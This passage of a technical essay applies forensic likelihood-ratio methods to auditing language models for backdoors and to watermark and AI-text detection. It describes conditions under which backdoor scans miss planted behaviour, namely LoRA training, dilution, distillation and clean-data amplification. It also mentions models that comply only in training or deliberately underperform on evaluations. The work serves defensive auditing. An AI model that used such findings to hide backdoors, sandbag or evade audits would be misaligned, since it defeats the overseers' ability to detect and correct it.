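Bulut's counts give a detection rate of 40/47, or 85%, and a false-positive rate of 7/320, or 2.2%, so the LR of a flag is about 39. For a clean scan, the relevant rates are the shares of backdoored and clean models that the scan does not flag:

LR of a clean scan = (7/47) / (313/320) ≈ 0.15

If an auditor starts with a 10% probability that the model has this kind of backdoor, a clean scan lowers it to about 1.7%. Bulut's 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 73% to 96%, which gives a likelihood ratio for a clean scan of about 0.28 to 0.04.

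Now suppose that unknown later training has cut the detection rate to 30% without changing the false-positive rate. The 30% is hypothetical, since Bulut did not train the backdoored models any further. A clean scan would then have an LR of 0.70/0.978, or about 0.72, and would be almost no evidence, lowering the auditor's 10% only to 7.4%.

Bulut measured several conditions in which a clean scan is worth about as little:

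| What the scan had to find | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | LR of a flag | LR of a clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main redirect, all training mixes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 39 | 0.15 |
| Main redirect, 4% of training examples poisoned | 11 of 16 | 7 of 320 | 31 | 0.32 |
| An extra web request | 6 of 15 | 7 of 320 | 18 | 0.61 |
| One changed character in the address | 0 of 12 | 7 of 320 | 0 | 1.02 |
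| Main redirect, trained with LoRA | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | No estimate | 1.00 |
| Main redirect after later training (hypothetical) | 30% | 2.2% | 14 | 0.72 |

The second row is the best evidence here that a trace can fade while the behaviour remains. Bulut reduced the poisoned share of the training data from 22% to 4% by adding general coding examples, and the number of flagged models fell from 15 of 16 to 11 of 16. All of these models still followed the hidden rule on at least 95% of prompts containing the trigger.

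The LoRA result came from a blind spot in the method. One of the page's two tables covers a layer that LoRA training had not changed, so that table was empty. An auditor who knew this could discount the clean scan. But someone can merge LoRA's added weights into a model before releasing it, and the auditor may never learn how the model was trained.

Bulut also had the base model and the fine-tune each read six example tasks with correct answers, and listed the words that the fine-tune made more likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRA ones. Together, the two methods caught all 47 full fine-tunes. Clean scans from both methods are therefore stronger evidence against a backdoor than a clean scan from one, but the auditor can't simply multiply their LRs, because the same later training could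 weaken both signals.

### No trigger in n prompts

For the query route, the calculation used earlier for false alarms in innocent models gives an upper limit on how often a behaviour appears. If a fraction p of prompts would set it off, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 300 clean prompts, the upper limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

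The approximation is slightly too high when n is small. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule. For that result, 3/n gives an upper limit of 19%, and the exact formula gives 17%. Bulut reports a higher limit, 21%, because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.

This limit covers only prompts like those in the sample. In Hasan and Hossain's study, no backdoor showed up in any of one model's 20 chains, although they had trained backdoors into that model too. The chains ran for up to ten steps, but each step depends on the one before, so n is 20, not 200. If the starting prompts had been a random sample of ordinary requests, the upper limit would be 14%. That limit could be correct for ordinary requests even if the model misbehaved for anyone who knew a trigger.

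Running more prompts does not solve this problem, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random. If a trigger occurs in one in ten million ordinary requests, an auditor could run three million of them without seeing the hidden behaviour and correctly report that fewer than one in a million sets it off. An attacker who knows the trigger can still type it every time.

The sample can also miss a condition that never occurs in testing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* lists, for example, models that comply only when they appear to be in training and models that deliberately do badly on evaluations. If a behaviour depends on whether somebody is testing the model, even a million test prompts may not show how the model behaves in use.

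### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activation comparisons can work surprisingly well on models trained for a narrow purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 models with planted behaviours such as false beliefs, bad advice and a love of cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens. They converted the average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. This made a model trained on risky financial advice promote high-growth stocks when asked for a clean joke.

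A language model acting as investigator used these clues to identify the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 interactions. Finding the details was harder. The investigator with the clues earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the one without them.

Mixing other data into the training weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated web text for every ten training examples reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts the investigator usually failed. In one Llama model, the planted false beliefs weakened too, so some of the fading there reflected weaker behaviour. The other two models kept more of their false beliefs, so their traces faded faster than the behaviour. Broad chat training left few traces or none.

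In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of mixing while holding the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They planted harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. A detector that describes activations in words became clearly less accurate after equal mixing in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two, and about the same in four. Mixing can therefore make a behaviour harder to detect, but an auditor can't assume that it did, or by how much.

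Distillation had a more consistent effect. When a new model learned the habit by imitating a planted model's answers, the detector identified the habit 16% of the time on average, compared with 41% for planted models of the same architecture. The new models showed the habit about as often as the planted models they imitated. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that training on unnatural examples leaves a stylistic trace in the planted model, which a new model does not pick up from ordinary-looking answers.

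The results of audits that combine several methods also depend on how the model was trained. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents describing them than in models trained on examples of them. Further training against confession made the audits harder.

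Newer methods can detect fainter or less obvious traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared models' output scores and found words such as "cats" and "kitten" in a model that had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding the planted change in all ten models tested, with "0% method-level false positives". That figure is actually a miss rate, because it counts failures to find a planted behaviour. A separate test found no spurious signal when there was no fine-tuning difference. That test is much easier than Bulut's 320 clean fine-tunes, because an innocent fine-tune also changes a model.

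These mixing experiments added the other data while planting the behaviour. Fine-tuning a model after it has been backdoored could have a larger or smaller effect on the trace.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can make a hidden behaviour stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026). They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German.

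Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists to the original 5,000, all written by the model for other users without the German instruction. The fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data always pairs the number task with the name Michael, so training can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, and that leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this as a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that reaches ordinary conversations mentioning Michael is

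L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

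The experimental results are broadly consistent. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where a white patch in the corner was supposed to make the model label any digit as a 7. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the patch's success rate on digits that were never poisoned from 9.8% to 60.5%.

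The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, with an instruction to cheat in the system prompt. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the cheating prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean answers under a normal prompt replaced 80% of the examples, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt was only 4.5%, so a test that used only normal prompts would have missed the change.

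The study, which used small models and artificial data, shows that an auditor could train a test model on a suspicious batch of data and correctly find no backdoor, yet one could appear when a developer trains on that batch combined with harmless data. It does not show that later clean fine-tuning activates a dormant backdoor, because the clean and poisoned examples were part of the same training run.

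A weaker signal therefore does not necessarily mean a less dangerous model. In Minder and colleagues' study, unrelated web text made traces harder to read, while in Clarke and colleagues' study, closely matched data made a backdoor more active. Neither study measured both effects in the same models. Someone could do that by scanning Clarke and colleagues' models at each level of dilution and comparing the strength of the trace with the rate of German answers.

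### Planted controls

An auditor can learn how far to trust a clean scan by running the same scan on models with a known hidden behaviour. The auditor plants a behaviour, trains the model further by increasing amounts, and records when the scan stops detecting it. Each combination of training type and amount would be one cell of the validation grid. The NIST experiments used the same approach, diluting known DNA samples until alleles dropped out.

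At each stage, the tester has to use the trigger to check whether the behaviour still works. Otherwise a removed backdoor would look like a missed one. The following results are invented to show the difference, with 30 planted models at each stage:

| Further training examples | Backdoor still works | Working backdoors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 1,000 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
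| 10,000 | 24 of 30 | 12 of 24 |
| 100,000 | 6 of 30 | 1 of 6 |

If the scan flags none of the models that have lost their backdoor, 18 of the 30 models would have clean scans after 10,000 examples, and 12 of those 18 would still have a working backdoor. If the tester requires a detection rate of at least 80%, the published detection limit would be 1,000 examples of this kind of training. An auditor could rely on a clean scan up to that limit, but not if the amount of further training were unknown.

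If the scan flags every control, 14 controls are enough to support a detection rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean prompts. Supporting a rate of at least 90% takes 29 controls. Clean models also have to go through the same further training.

The controls also have to resemble real models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking that a planted model behaves normally without the trigger and has kept its general abilities. Across 19 small planted models, one common method of reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A damaged control could therefore make a scan look less sensitive than it is. Other training artefacts can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find, so Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting each behaviour in several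 ways, including by distillation.

Wang and colleagues also describe a convenient way to produce weaker controls, which is to average the planted model with its original version:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

In this formula, q is the planted model's share. Lowering it from 1 to 0 moves the model back to the original in steps as small as the tester likes, without further training. This helps testers find the faintest behaviour that a scan can detect. Averaging cannot replace further training, because it shrinks the whole planted change at once, while further training may erase the trace but leave the behaviour. Testers should also continue training some controls after the backdoor disappears, in case it returns.

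An auditor can also plant a harmless behaviour in a copy of the suspect model and repeat the scan. This tests the method on the suspect model's own architecture and training history. A freshly planted behaviour is probably easy to find, since Minder and colleagues could still detect recent narrow training when they compared a model with a version from before its chat training. Finding the planted behaviour would not prove that the scan could find an older one. But if the scan misses even the planted behaviour, its clean result on the suspect model is very weak evidence that nothing is hidden there.

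## Should an unknown change be averaged over, bounded or stated as an assumption?

An examiner tests a 200-token text for a green-list watermark and finds 115 green tokens. As before, suppose that unmarked text averages 50% green and unedited marked text 75%. The p-value is about 0.02 whatever edits people made. But calculating the LR also requires the probability of finding 115 green tokens in a marked text, which depends on how much of the watermark survived the edits.

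With a retention of ε, each token in marked text is green with probability 0.5 + 0.25ε. Dividing by 0.5, the probability for unmarked text, gives a factor of 1 + 0.5ε for each green token and, by the same reasoning, 1 − 0.5ε for each red one. The LR for "marked" is the product over all 200 tokens:

LR(ε) = (1 + 0.5ε)¹¹⁵ × (1 − 0.5ε)⁸⁵

| Retention ε | LR for "marked" |
|---|---|
| 1 (no edits) | 1/217,000 |
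| 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0 (signal gone) | 1 |

An examiner who assumes that nobody edited the text would report overwhelming evidence that it is unmarked, since an unedited marked text should have about 150 green tokens. But if 30% of the signal survived, the expected number is 115, the count observed here, and the evidence favours marking by almost ten to one. Ignoring the edits would often reverse the conclusion in this way, because about half of marked texts that keep 30% of the signal have 115 green tokens or fewer.

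The likelihood ratio is at most 9.6 at any level of retention, so this text favors marking by no more than about ten to one. Its p-value of 0.02 does not mean the odds are fifty to one.

### Averaging over the possible changes

Call the unknown transformation T. The general formula averages the probability of the evidence E over every possible change t, separately under each hypothesis:

LR = [Σₜ P(E | H₁, t) P(t | H₁)] / [Σₜ P(E | H₂, t) P(t | H₂)]

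H₁ is the hypothesis that the text is marked, and H₂ that it is not. The weights P(t | H₁) and P(t | H₂) are the probabilities of change t under each hypothesis, and someone has to supply them. In the watermark example, the denominator of the LR is the same for every edit, so only the weights for marked text matter. If the examiner treats every retention from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the averaged LR is about 3.3.

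The LR depends on the weights the examiner chooses. If the examiner believes that edits always remove at least half the signal, and spreads the weight evenly over remaining fractions from 0 to 0.5, the LR is 6.1. Spreading the weight evenly from 0.5 to 1 gives an LR of 0.47, which favours "unmarked" by about two to one. A reader who sees only one of these LRs can't tell that a different assumption about editing would have reversed the direction of the evidence.

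Lund and Iyer (2017) point out in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that analysts give a weight of zero to any scenario they omit, probably more often for convenience than from conviction. Suppose the examiner is 90% sure that nobody edited a marked text and assigns the other 10% to a retention of 0.3. The LR is then 0.96, so a 10% doubt turns overwhelming evidence into almost none.

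The weights can also differ between the hypotheses, because someone who submits a model's text as their own has a reason to paraphrase it that an honest writer lacks. A similar unknown in DNA analysis is how another possible donor might be related to the suspect. The software STRmix can average over the possible relationships, and in the formula Gill and colleagues give, this average appears only under the alternative hypothesis. STRmix's developer Buckleton explains that the user enters the population size and the average number of children per family. Demographers can supply these figures, but an examiner has no comparable data on how heavily people edit watermarked essays.

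The LR of 101 in Cuellar's zipper case came from a guess that the state had 100 non-matching zipper pulls for every matching one. Nobody knows the true number, and a guess of ten would have given an LR of 11. Forensic statisticians generally recommend leaving such guesses to the judge or jury, but Cuellar doubts that a juror could make an educated guess either.

An analyst can sometimes choose a method that depends less on the unknown weights. In *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data*, Ypma, Maaskant-van Wijk and colleagues (2020) built a system that uses RNA to test which body fluids a stain contains. They didn't know how often each fluid would be present for innocent reasons, so they assumed each of eight fluids was in half of all samples. Simple logistic regression performed as well as more flexible methods, and its results changed less when they varied this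 assumption. Developers of AI detectors could compare methods in the same way.

### What bad weights can and cannot do

In the watermark example, poorly chosen weights do limited damage to innocent writers. *Turing's rule*, which *Are low LRs reliable?* applies to DNA, puts a limit on misleading evidence:

P(LR > x | H₂) ≤ 1/x

The rule holds for the averaged LR with any weights, provided that the examiner fixes the weights before seeing the count and has the right probabilities for unmarked text. At most about 30% of unmarked texts could therefore get an LR above 3.3. The actual share is about 2%, because a higher averaged LR always requires more green tokens.

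Marked texts have no such protection. If the weights favour light editing and the real editing was heavy, the LR can strongly support the wrong hypothesis, as it did under the assumption of no edits. Innocent cases also lose the protection when the examiner doesn't know the probabilities under H₂, as with tests that rely on control models.

The examiner could avoid choosing weights by using the retention that fits the text best, which here is 0.3. But this method can never give an LR below 1, because a retention of 0 always gives exactly 1. No text would count as evidence in favour of its author, however few green tokens it had. EuroForMix's lenient results for non-contributors had a similar cause.

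### Can a change add evidence?

Sometimes the change has nothing to do with which hypothesis is true, as when a website shortens every submission by the same random rule. Such a change cannot increase the evidence on average. The average of log LR when H₁ is true is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D(P ‖ Q), where P and Q are the distributions of the evidence under H₁ and H₂. If K is the random change, and PK and QK are the distributions after it, then

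D(PK ‖ QK) ≤ D(P ‖ Q)

This result is the data-processing inequality. It holds because the examiner could have made the same random change with dice, which contain no information about who wrote the text. The inequality also holds for an unknown change, as long as T has the same distribution under both hypotheses.

For a marked text of 200 tokens, the average log LR is about 26.2 before editing, or an LR of about 230 billion. At a known retention of 0.3, the average falls to about 2.26, or an LR of 9.6. By chance, an individual text can still give a stronger result after editing. A particular detector can also improve after a change if it made poor use of the original text, because the inequality limits the total evidence available, not how well one method uses it.

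The inequality may not hold when the change depends on the hypothesis. Suppose 60% of people who submit a model's text use a paraphraser that leaves recognisable phrasing, and only 5% of people who write their own text do. Finding that phrasing gives an LR of 0.60/0.05, or 12, even if the paraphraser removed every trace of the watermark, because the decision to paraphrase is itself evidence.

Such evidence is only as reliable as the estimates of how people behave. If 40% of honest writers use the same tool, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, the LR falls to 1.5. An examiner who knows only how often cheats paraphrase can't calculate the LR.

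### One number or a range?

Averaging gives a single LR, and forensic statisticians disagree about whether an expert should report anything else. The journal *Law, Probability and Risk* published an exchange on the question in 2016. *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, by Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, argued for one number. They see a probability as a person's degree of belief, which already expresses uncertainty, so they think it makes no sense to be uncertain about the probability itself. In their view, the share of people with a given DNA profile is a real quantity that an expert can estimate with a range, but an LR is not. They conclude that the expert should average over the unknown share and report the result.

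Suppose a suspect's profile matches a stain, and the expert has a database of n people, s of whom have the same profile. If the expert starts by treating every possible share as equally likely and also counts the suspect's own profile, Taroni and colleagues' formula for the probability that another person would match becomes

P(E | H₂) = (s + 2) / (n + 3)

One expert has a database of 97 people, none with the profile, and estimates the profile's share as 2/100. Another has a database of 9,997 people, 198 with the profile, and estimates the share as 200/10,000. Both report an LR of 50. If they also gave 95% ranges reflecting their uncertainty about the share, the first expert's would run from about 18 to 400, and the second's from about 44 to 58.

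Sjerps and colleagues used a similar example, with three experts, in their reply, *Uncertainty and LR* (2016). They accept the LR as the best framework but say that a single number leaves out information that courts need to judge reliability. They also say that the arguments their opponents present as logical are choices or opinions. In her slides for a panel that May, *Intervals for LRs panel* (2016), Sjerps added that an averaged LR near 1 can mean either weak evidence or a small dataset.

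In *Rejoinder*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues asked why knowing the reliability is essential when the likelihood ratio (LR) is already the best assessment of the evidence. They argued that a juror can multiply prior odds by 50 but not by a range from 18 to 400, and that if experts with different data reach different LRs, lawyers can explore the reasons in cross-examination. They accepted that experts should try different inputs to see how the LR changes, and that experts may round it, for example to "in the order of 500".

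One of Sjerps's slides suggests a good reason why reliability matters, which is that a decision maker may ask for more research. If somebody must decide today on this evidence alone, the average is enough. But if they can get more information with some effort, it helps to know how far the LR could move. The watermark examiner's LR of 3.3 could become 9.6 or 1/217,000 if the author's drafts showed how much editing took place, so the drafts would be well worth requesting. The LR of 0.96 from the examiner who was 90% sure of no edits also looks like weak evidence, but it combines two possibilities that support opposite conclusions, one of them overwhelmingly.

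Others take a position in between. *Admitting to uncertainty in the LR* (2016) says that reporting the uncertainty is the best practice for now, because full averaging is possible only in the simplest cases. In *Assessing Uncertainty in LR Assignments from DNA Evidence*, STRmix's developers agree that the best LR to report would average over most of the identifiable uncertainty, but in 2023 they were not certain that they could calculate it.

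### A lattice of assumptions

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at NIST, object to the single number for a different reason. Under Bayes' rule, people update their own odds with their own LR. The rule doesn't justify a juror using an expert's LR instead, since the expert made choices that the juror might not share. Averaging over models doesn't remove this difficulty, because another person could reasonably choose other weights and get a different result, as the three averages above (0.47, 3.3 and 6.1) show.

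Lund and Iyer propose that the expert lay out a lattice of assumptions, from weak ones at the top to strict ones at the bottom. For each set of assumptions, the expert reports the range of likelihood ratios from all the models that satisfy it and fit the available data. Stricter assumptions give narrower ranges, so together the ranges form what they call an uncertainty pyramid.

In one example, Lund and Iyer compare the refractive indices of ten glass fragments from a broken window and five from a suspect. Their lattice runs from the weakest assumption at the top, that refractive indices within one window can follow any continuous distribution, to the strongest at the bottom, that they follow a normal distribution with a known spread. They used 49 measurements from a single window to decide which distributions remained plausible. The choice among these substantially affected the LR, though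 textbook treatments of the same example had assumed the normal distribution.

Another example uses similarity scores for simulated fingerprints, with 10,000 pairs from the same finger and 100,000 from different fingers. No pair from different fingers scored above 36, so for a score of 37 the data put a lower limit on the LR but no upper limit. Any finite value would come from the analyst's model.

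The watermark text needs only a small lattice, in which each row is stricter than the one above:

| Assumption about retention | Range of LRs for "marked" |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1/217,000 to 9.6 |
| At most 0.5 | 1 to 9.6 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | 3.3 to 9.6 |
| Exactly 0.3 | 9.6 |

The LR is above 1 when some, but less than about 59%, of the signal survives. This threshold is more useful than the full range in the top row because readers can compare it with what they know about the case. A light proofread would probably leave more than 59% of the signal, and a complete rewrite would leave less.

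A full lattice would also vary the assumption that unedited marked text is 75% green. If the model was writing something predictable and only 65% of its tokens were green, the LR with no edits would be 0.86 instead of 1/217,000. A weak watermark that survived intact can produce the same count as a strong one that somebody partly erased.

Critics of the lattice can object that it leaves the problem to the reader, because a juror who receives a range from 1/217,000 to 9.6 can't combine it with prior odds. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) argues that the LR remains the most informative summary, and that experts should explain how and on what basis they constructed it. Lund and Iyer consider an explanation of the assumptions insufficient, because it doesn't show what LRs other reasonable assumptions would have given. They say that a range too wide to be useful is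 a reason to doubt that the LR is fit for the purpose, and doesn't justify using whichever number the expert can calculate.

They acknowledge that their own proposal still involves personal judgment, because someone must decide which models are plausible. They recommend setting the criterion for plausibility before looking at the LRs it allows. They don't say how narrow a range has to be, and a range covers only the models the analyst thought to try.

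In practice an expert can combine the two approaches. *Addressing uncertain assumptions in DNA evidence evaluation* (Kruijver, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) describes software that averages over several scenarios, such as different relationships between the contributors, and then shows how the LR changes with the weights given to them. Taroni and colleagues also accept this kind of check, so the two camps disagree more about what a court should see than about what an expert should calculate.

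### Reporting a lower bound

A third option is to report the least favourable LR that the assumptions allow:

LR(low) = minₜ P(E | H₁, t) / maxₜ P(E | H₂, t)

DNA analysts have used this approach when the parties dispute how many people contributed to a mixture. *Estimating the number of contributors to two-, three-, and four-person mixtures* describes how analysts usually choose the number that makes the evidence most probable under the defence's hypothesis.

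STRmix calculates its lower bound differently, by recalculating the LR many times with slightly different values for uncertain inputs, such as how common each allele is, and reporting a low percentile of the results. Buckleton says the developers also prefer modelling choices that tend to reduce the LR. Taroni and colleagues object that a lower bound is arbitrary, because it amounts to choosing an improbable value for the unknown quantity.

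In some cases, the bound has also held less often than its stated confidence level. The program's makers, STRmix (2020), tested a 99% lower bound that covered only one source of variation, the randomness of the program's simulation. It held between 76% and 100% of the time, depending on the profile. Bright, Lee and colleagues (2021) reply in *Revisiting the STRmix™ likelihood ratio probability interval coverage considering multiple factors* that this bound is only one of several cautious steps in the calculation. That is reassuring about the final likelihood ratio but makes the "99%" hard to interpret. A percentile also covers only the inputs that the program varies, so a similar bound for an AI detector would not cover an unknown fine-tune unless the developer had included fine-tuning among those inputs.

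Experts also disagree about which value in a range is most cautious. American guidelines from SWGDAM, the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, give an example where calculations for different populations produce LRs of 4, 1 and 0.1. Under these guidelines, a laboratory that reports only one LR should report 0.1, because reporting the value closest to 1 would leave out evidence in the suspect's favour. The University of Dundee's *Robustness* recommends choosing a value closer to 1, to avoid overstating the case for either side.

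For the watermark text, the lowest value is 1/217,000. Reporting it would protect the author but would present the assumption of no edits as powerful evidence of innocence. The value closest to 1 is 1 itself, which would not be evidence either way. STRmix's developers suggest that an inconclusive report may be best when the lower and upper bounds fall on either side of 1, as they do here.

If the signal may have vanished, a worst-case bound can never support the claim that a text was marked, because a retention of 0 gives an LR of 1 for every text. To get a useful bound, the examiner has to defend a minimum retention, as Ye had to for a whole collection. With a minimum of 0.1, a text with 150 green tokens has an LR of at least 116. The same minimum doesn't help with 115 green tokens, because the LR would be tiny if the text had been only lightly edited.

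### Choosing between them

| Option | What the examiner must supply | Result for 115 green tokens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume one retention | A single value | 1/217,000 for no edits, 9.6 for 0.3 | A wrong value can reverse the conclusion |
| Average | Weights for every change under each hypothesis | 0.47, 3.3 or 6.1 with the weights above | The number can hide an arbitrary choice of weights |
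| Worst-case bound | Limits on the possible changes | At least 1/217,000 with no limits, at least 3.3 for retention from 0.1 to 0.5 | Without good limits it can be empty |
| Table of assumptions | Several sets of assumptions and reasons for each | Above 1 if retention is between 0 and about 0.59 | The reader may not know which row to use |

The average is best when the examiner has data on what people do to texts or models like this one, because the weights then reflect actual practice. Without such data, a bound is easier to defend if the examiner has good reasons for a minimum and maximum retention. An examiner who has neither can still give the table and identify the retention at which the evidence changes direction.

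The choice matters less when the evidence is strong. For the text with 150 green tokens, weighting every retention equally gives an LR of more than 30 billion, and the bound with a minimum retention of 0.1 is 116. Both favour marking by more than 100 to 1. For the text with 115 green tokens, no calculation can determine whether the evidence favours marking without more information about the edits.

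## When should a detector return no conclusion?

A detector can fail to settle a case because the evidence favors neither conclusion by much, because the detector has too little statistical power on the material, or because nobody has validated it on that kind of material. An examiner could report all three as "inconclusive", but each calls for different wording and different next steps.

Evidence is nearly neutral when the detector works on this kind of material but the score is about equally common under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 1.

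A detector with too little power gives a likelihood ratio near 1 whatever the score. On ten-token passages, for example, one AI-text detector flagged 3.7% of the machine-written ones and 4.8% of the human-written ones. The examiner could have known before running the detector that its result would be useless.

Outside the validation range, the likelihood ratio is unknown and could strongly favour either hypothesis. In results that Jia and colleagues collected, one image detector was right 79.2% of the time overall but only 0.1% of the time on re-digitised images, such as photographs of a screen, which is far worse than guessing. Another detector was right 75.4% of the time overall and 79.5% of the time on re-digitised images, so an examiner could not have predicted the first detector's failure from the type of change alone.

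| Situation | What the examiner can write | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Near-neutral evidence | The result is about equally probable either way | Look for other evidence, such as drafts |
| Too little power | This test cannot answer the question for a text this short | Get more text or use a more sensitive test |
| Outside the validation range | The test's error rates on this material are unknown | Test known samples from the same conditions |

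### How text length changes the error rate

Many AI-text detectors give each token a score and average the scores, and these averages vary more in short texts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a cutoff chosen on long texts. If n₀ is the length used to set the cutoff and n is the length of the disputed text, then

false-positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

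Here z is the cutoff's distance above the human average at n₀, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For a 1% false-positive rate at 200 tokens, z = 2.33. At 50 tokens, √(50/200) = 0.5, so the same cutoff is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it.

The formula assumes that the human average is the same at every length. In November 2026, Janga and Zhan finished collecting data to test this assumption on three detectors. Log-likelihood uses the probability that GPT-2, a small model, gives each token. Log-rank uses each token's rank in GPT-2's predictions, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews. A Llama model and a Mistral model generated the machine texts.

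The false-positive rates below use a single cutoff, chosen to flag 5% of 200-token human texts. The detection rates use a separate cutoff for each text length, again with the aim of flagging 5% of human texts.

| Tokens | Binoculars: false positives, single cutoff | Log-likelihood: false positives, single cutoff | Binoculars: detection rate, separate cutoffs | Log-likelihood: detection rate, separate cutoffs |
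|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Binoculars gave human texts the same average score at every length, and its false positives rose roughly as the formula predicts as texts got shorter, reaching 36% at ten tokens. The average log-likelihood score of human texts fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at ten, probably because GPT-2 has little context for the first few words. Short human texts therefore rarely reached the cutoff. The average for machine texts also fell, from −3.00 to −5.35, so log-likelihood produced few false positives on short texts but also detected fewer machine texts.

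### A rule for abstaining

Janga and Zhan correct the false-positive rate by calibrating within length bins, which means comparing each text only with human texts of similar length. If m human passages are available in a bin, the p-value of a disputed passage is

p = (1 + number of human passages scoring at least as high) / (m + 1)

Suppose a disputed passage outscores all 99 human passages in its bin, so its p-value is 1/100. If a human wrote it, and it comes from the same mix of sources as the other 99, each of the 100 passages is equally likely to have the top score. The chance of a false alarm at this level is therefore 1 in 100, whether or not the scores follow a normal distribution.

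Janga and Zhan redrew the calibration and test sets 300 times. For every detector and length, the false-positive rate averaged between 4.9% and 5.0%, although a single draw could miss the target by about 1.7 percentage points. Using one wide bin for 10 to 100 tokens did not work, because Binoculars then flagged 10.6% of human texts at ten tokens and 1.4% at a hundred.

A detector with a correct false-positive rate can still miss too many machine-written texts to be useful, so Janga and Zhan add a rule for abstaining. They estimate the detection rate in each bin from texts known to be machine-written. If the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, the detector returns no conclusion for any text in that bin.

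With a floor of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars returned a conclusion, and only at 200 tokens. With a floor of 30%, all three returned conclusions at 200 tokens but not below. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80% of machine texts, but they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

The rule preserves the guarantee on false positives because it depends on a text's length and not on its score. The human texts that get a verdict are an ordinary sample of human texts of the same length, so the detector still flags about 5% of them.

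When a detector abstains on scores just below its cutoff, its false positive rate depends on whether the abstentions are counted. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 human-written texts and abstains on 600 others. It has wrongly flagged 5% of all the texts, but 12.5% of the 400 that got a verdict. Anyone using a watermark detector with an uncertain band of scores needs to know which of these two rates its developer reports.

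The rule compares the upper end of the confidence interval with the 80% floor, so a detector with very little test data can pass. A detector that caught five of ten machine-written texts would pass because its upper limit would be 81%. Using the lower end would be safer, though it would have made little difference here because the test sets were large.

The 30% floor applies to the average detection rate across models, so a detector can clear it while missing most texts from one model. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 36.3% of machine texts overall, but it caught 61.1% of those from Llama and only 11.5% of those from Mistral. The false-positive guarantee also holds only on average. At 50 tokens, log-likelihood flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia texts and 0.8% of news stories. Janga and Zhan warn that groups such as non-native writers need their own calibration.

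When the detector does not abstain, the procedure labels every text below the cutoff "human", which is too strong a conclusion. At 200 tokens and a 5% false-positive rate, a flag from Binoculars has a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of machine writing, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.41/0.95, or about 0.43. Someone who started at even odds would still put the probability of machine writing at 30% after seeing no flag.

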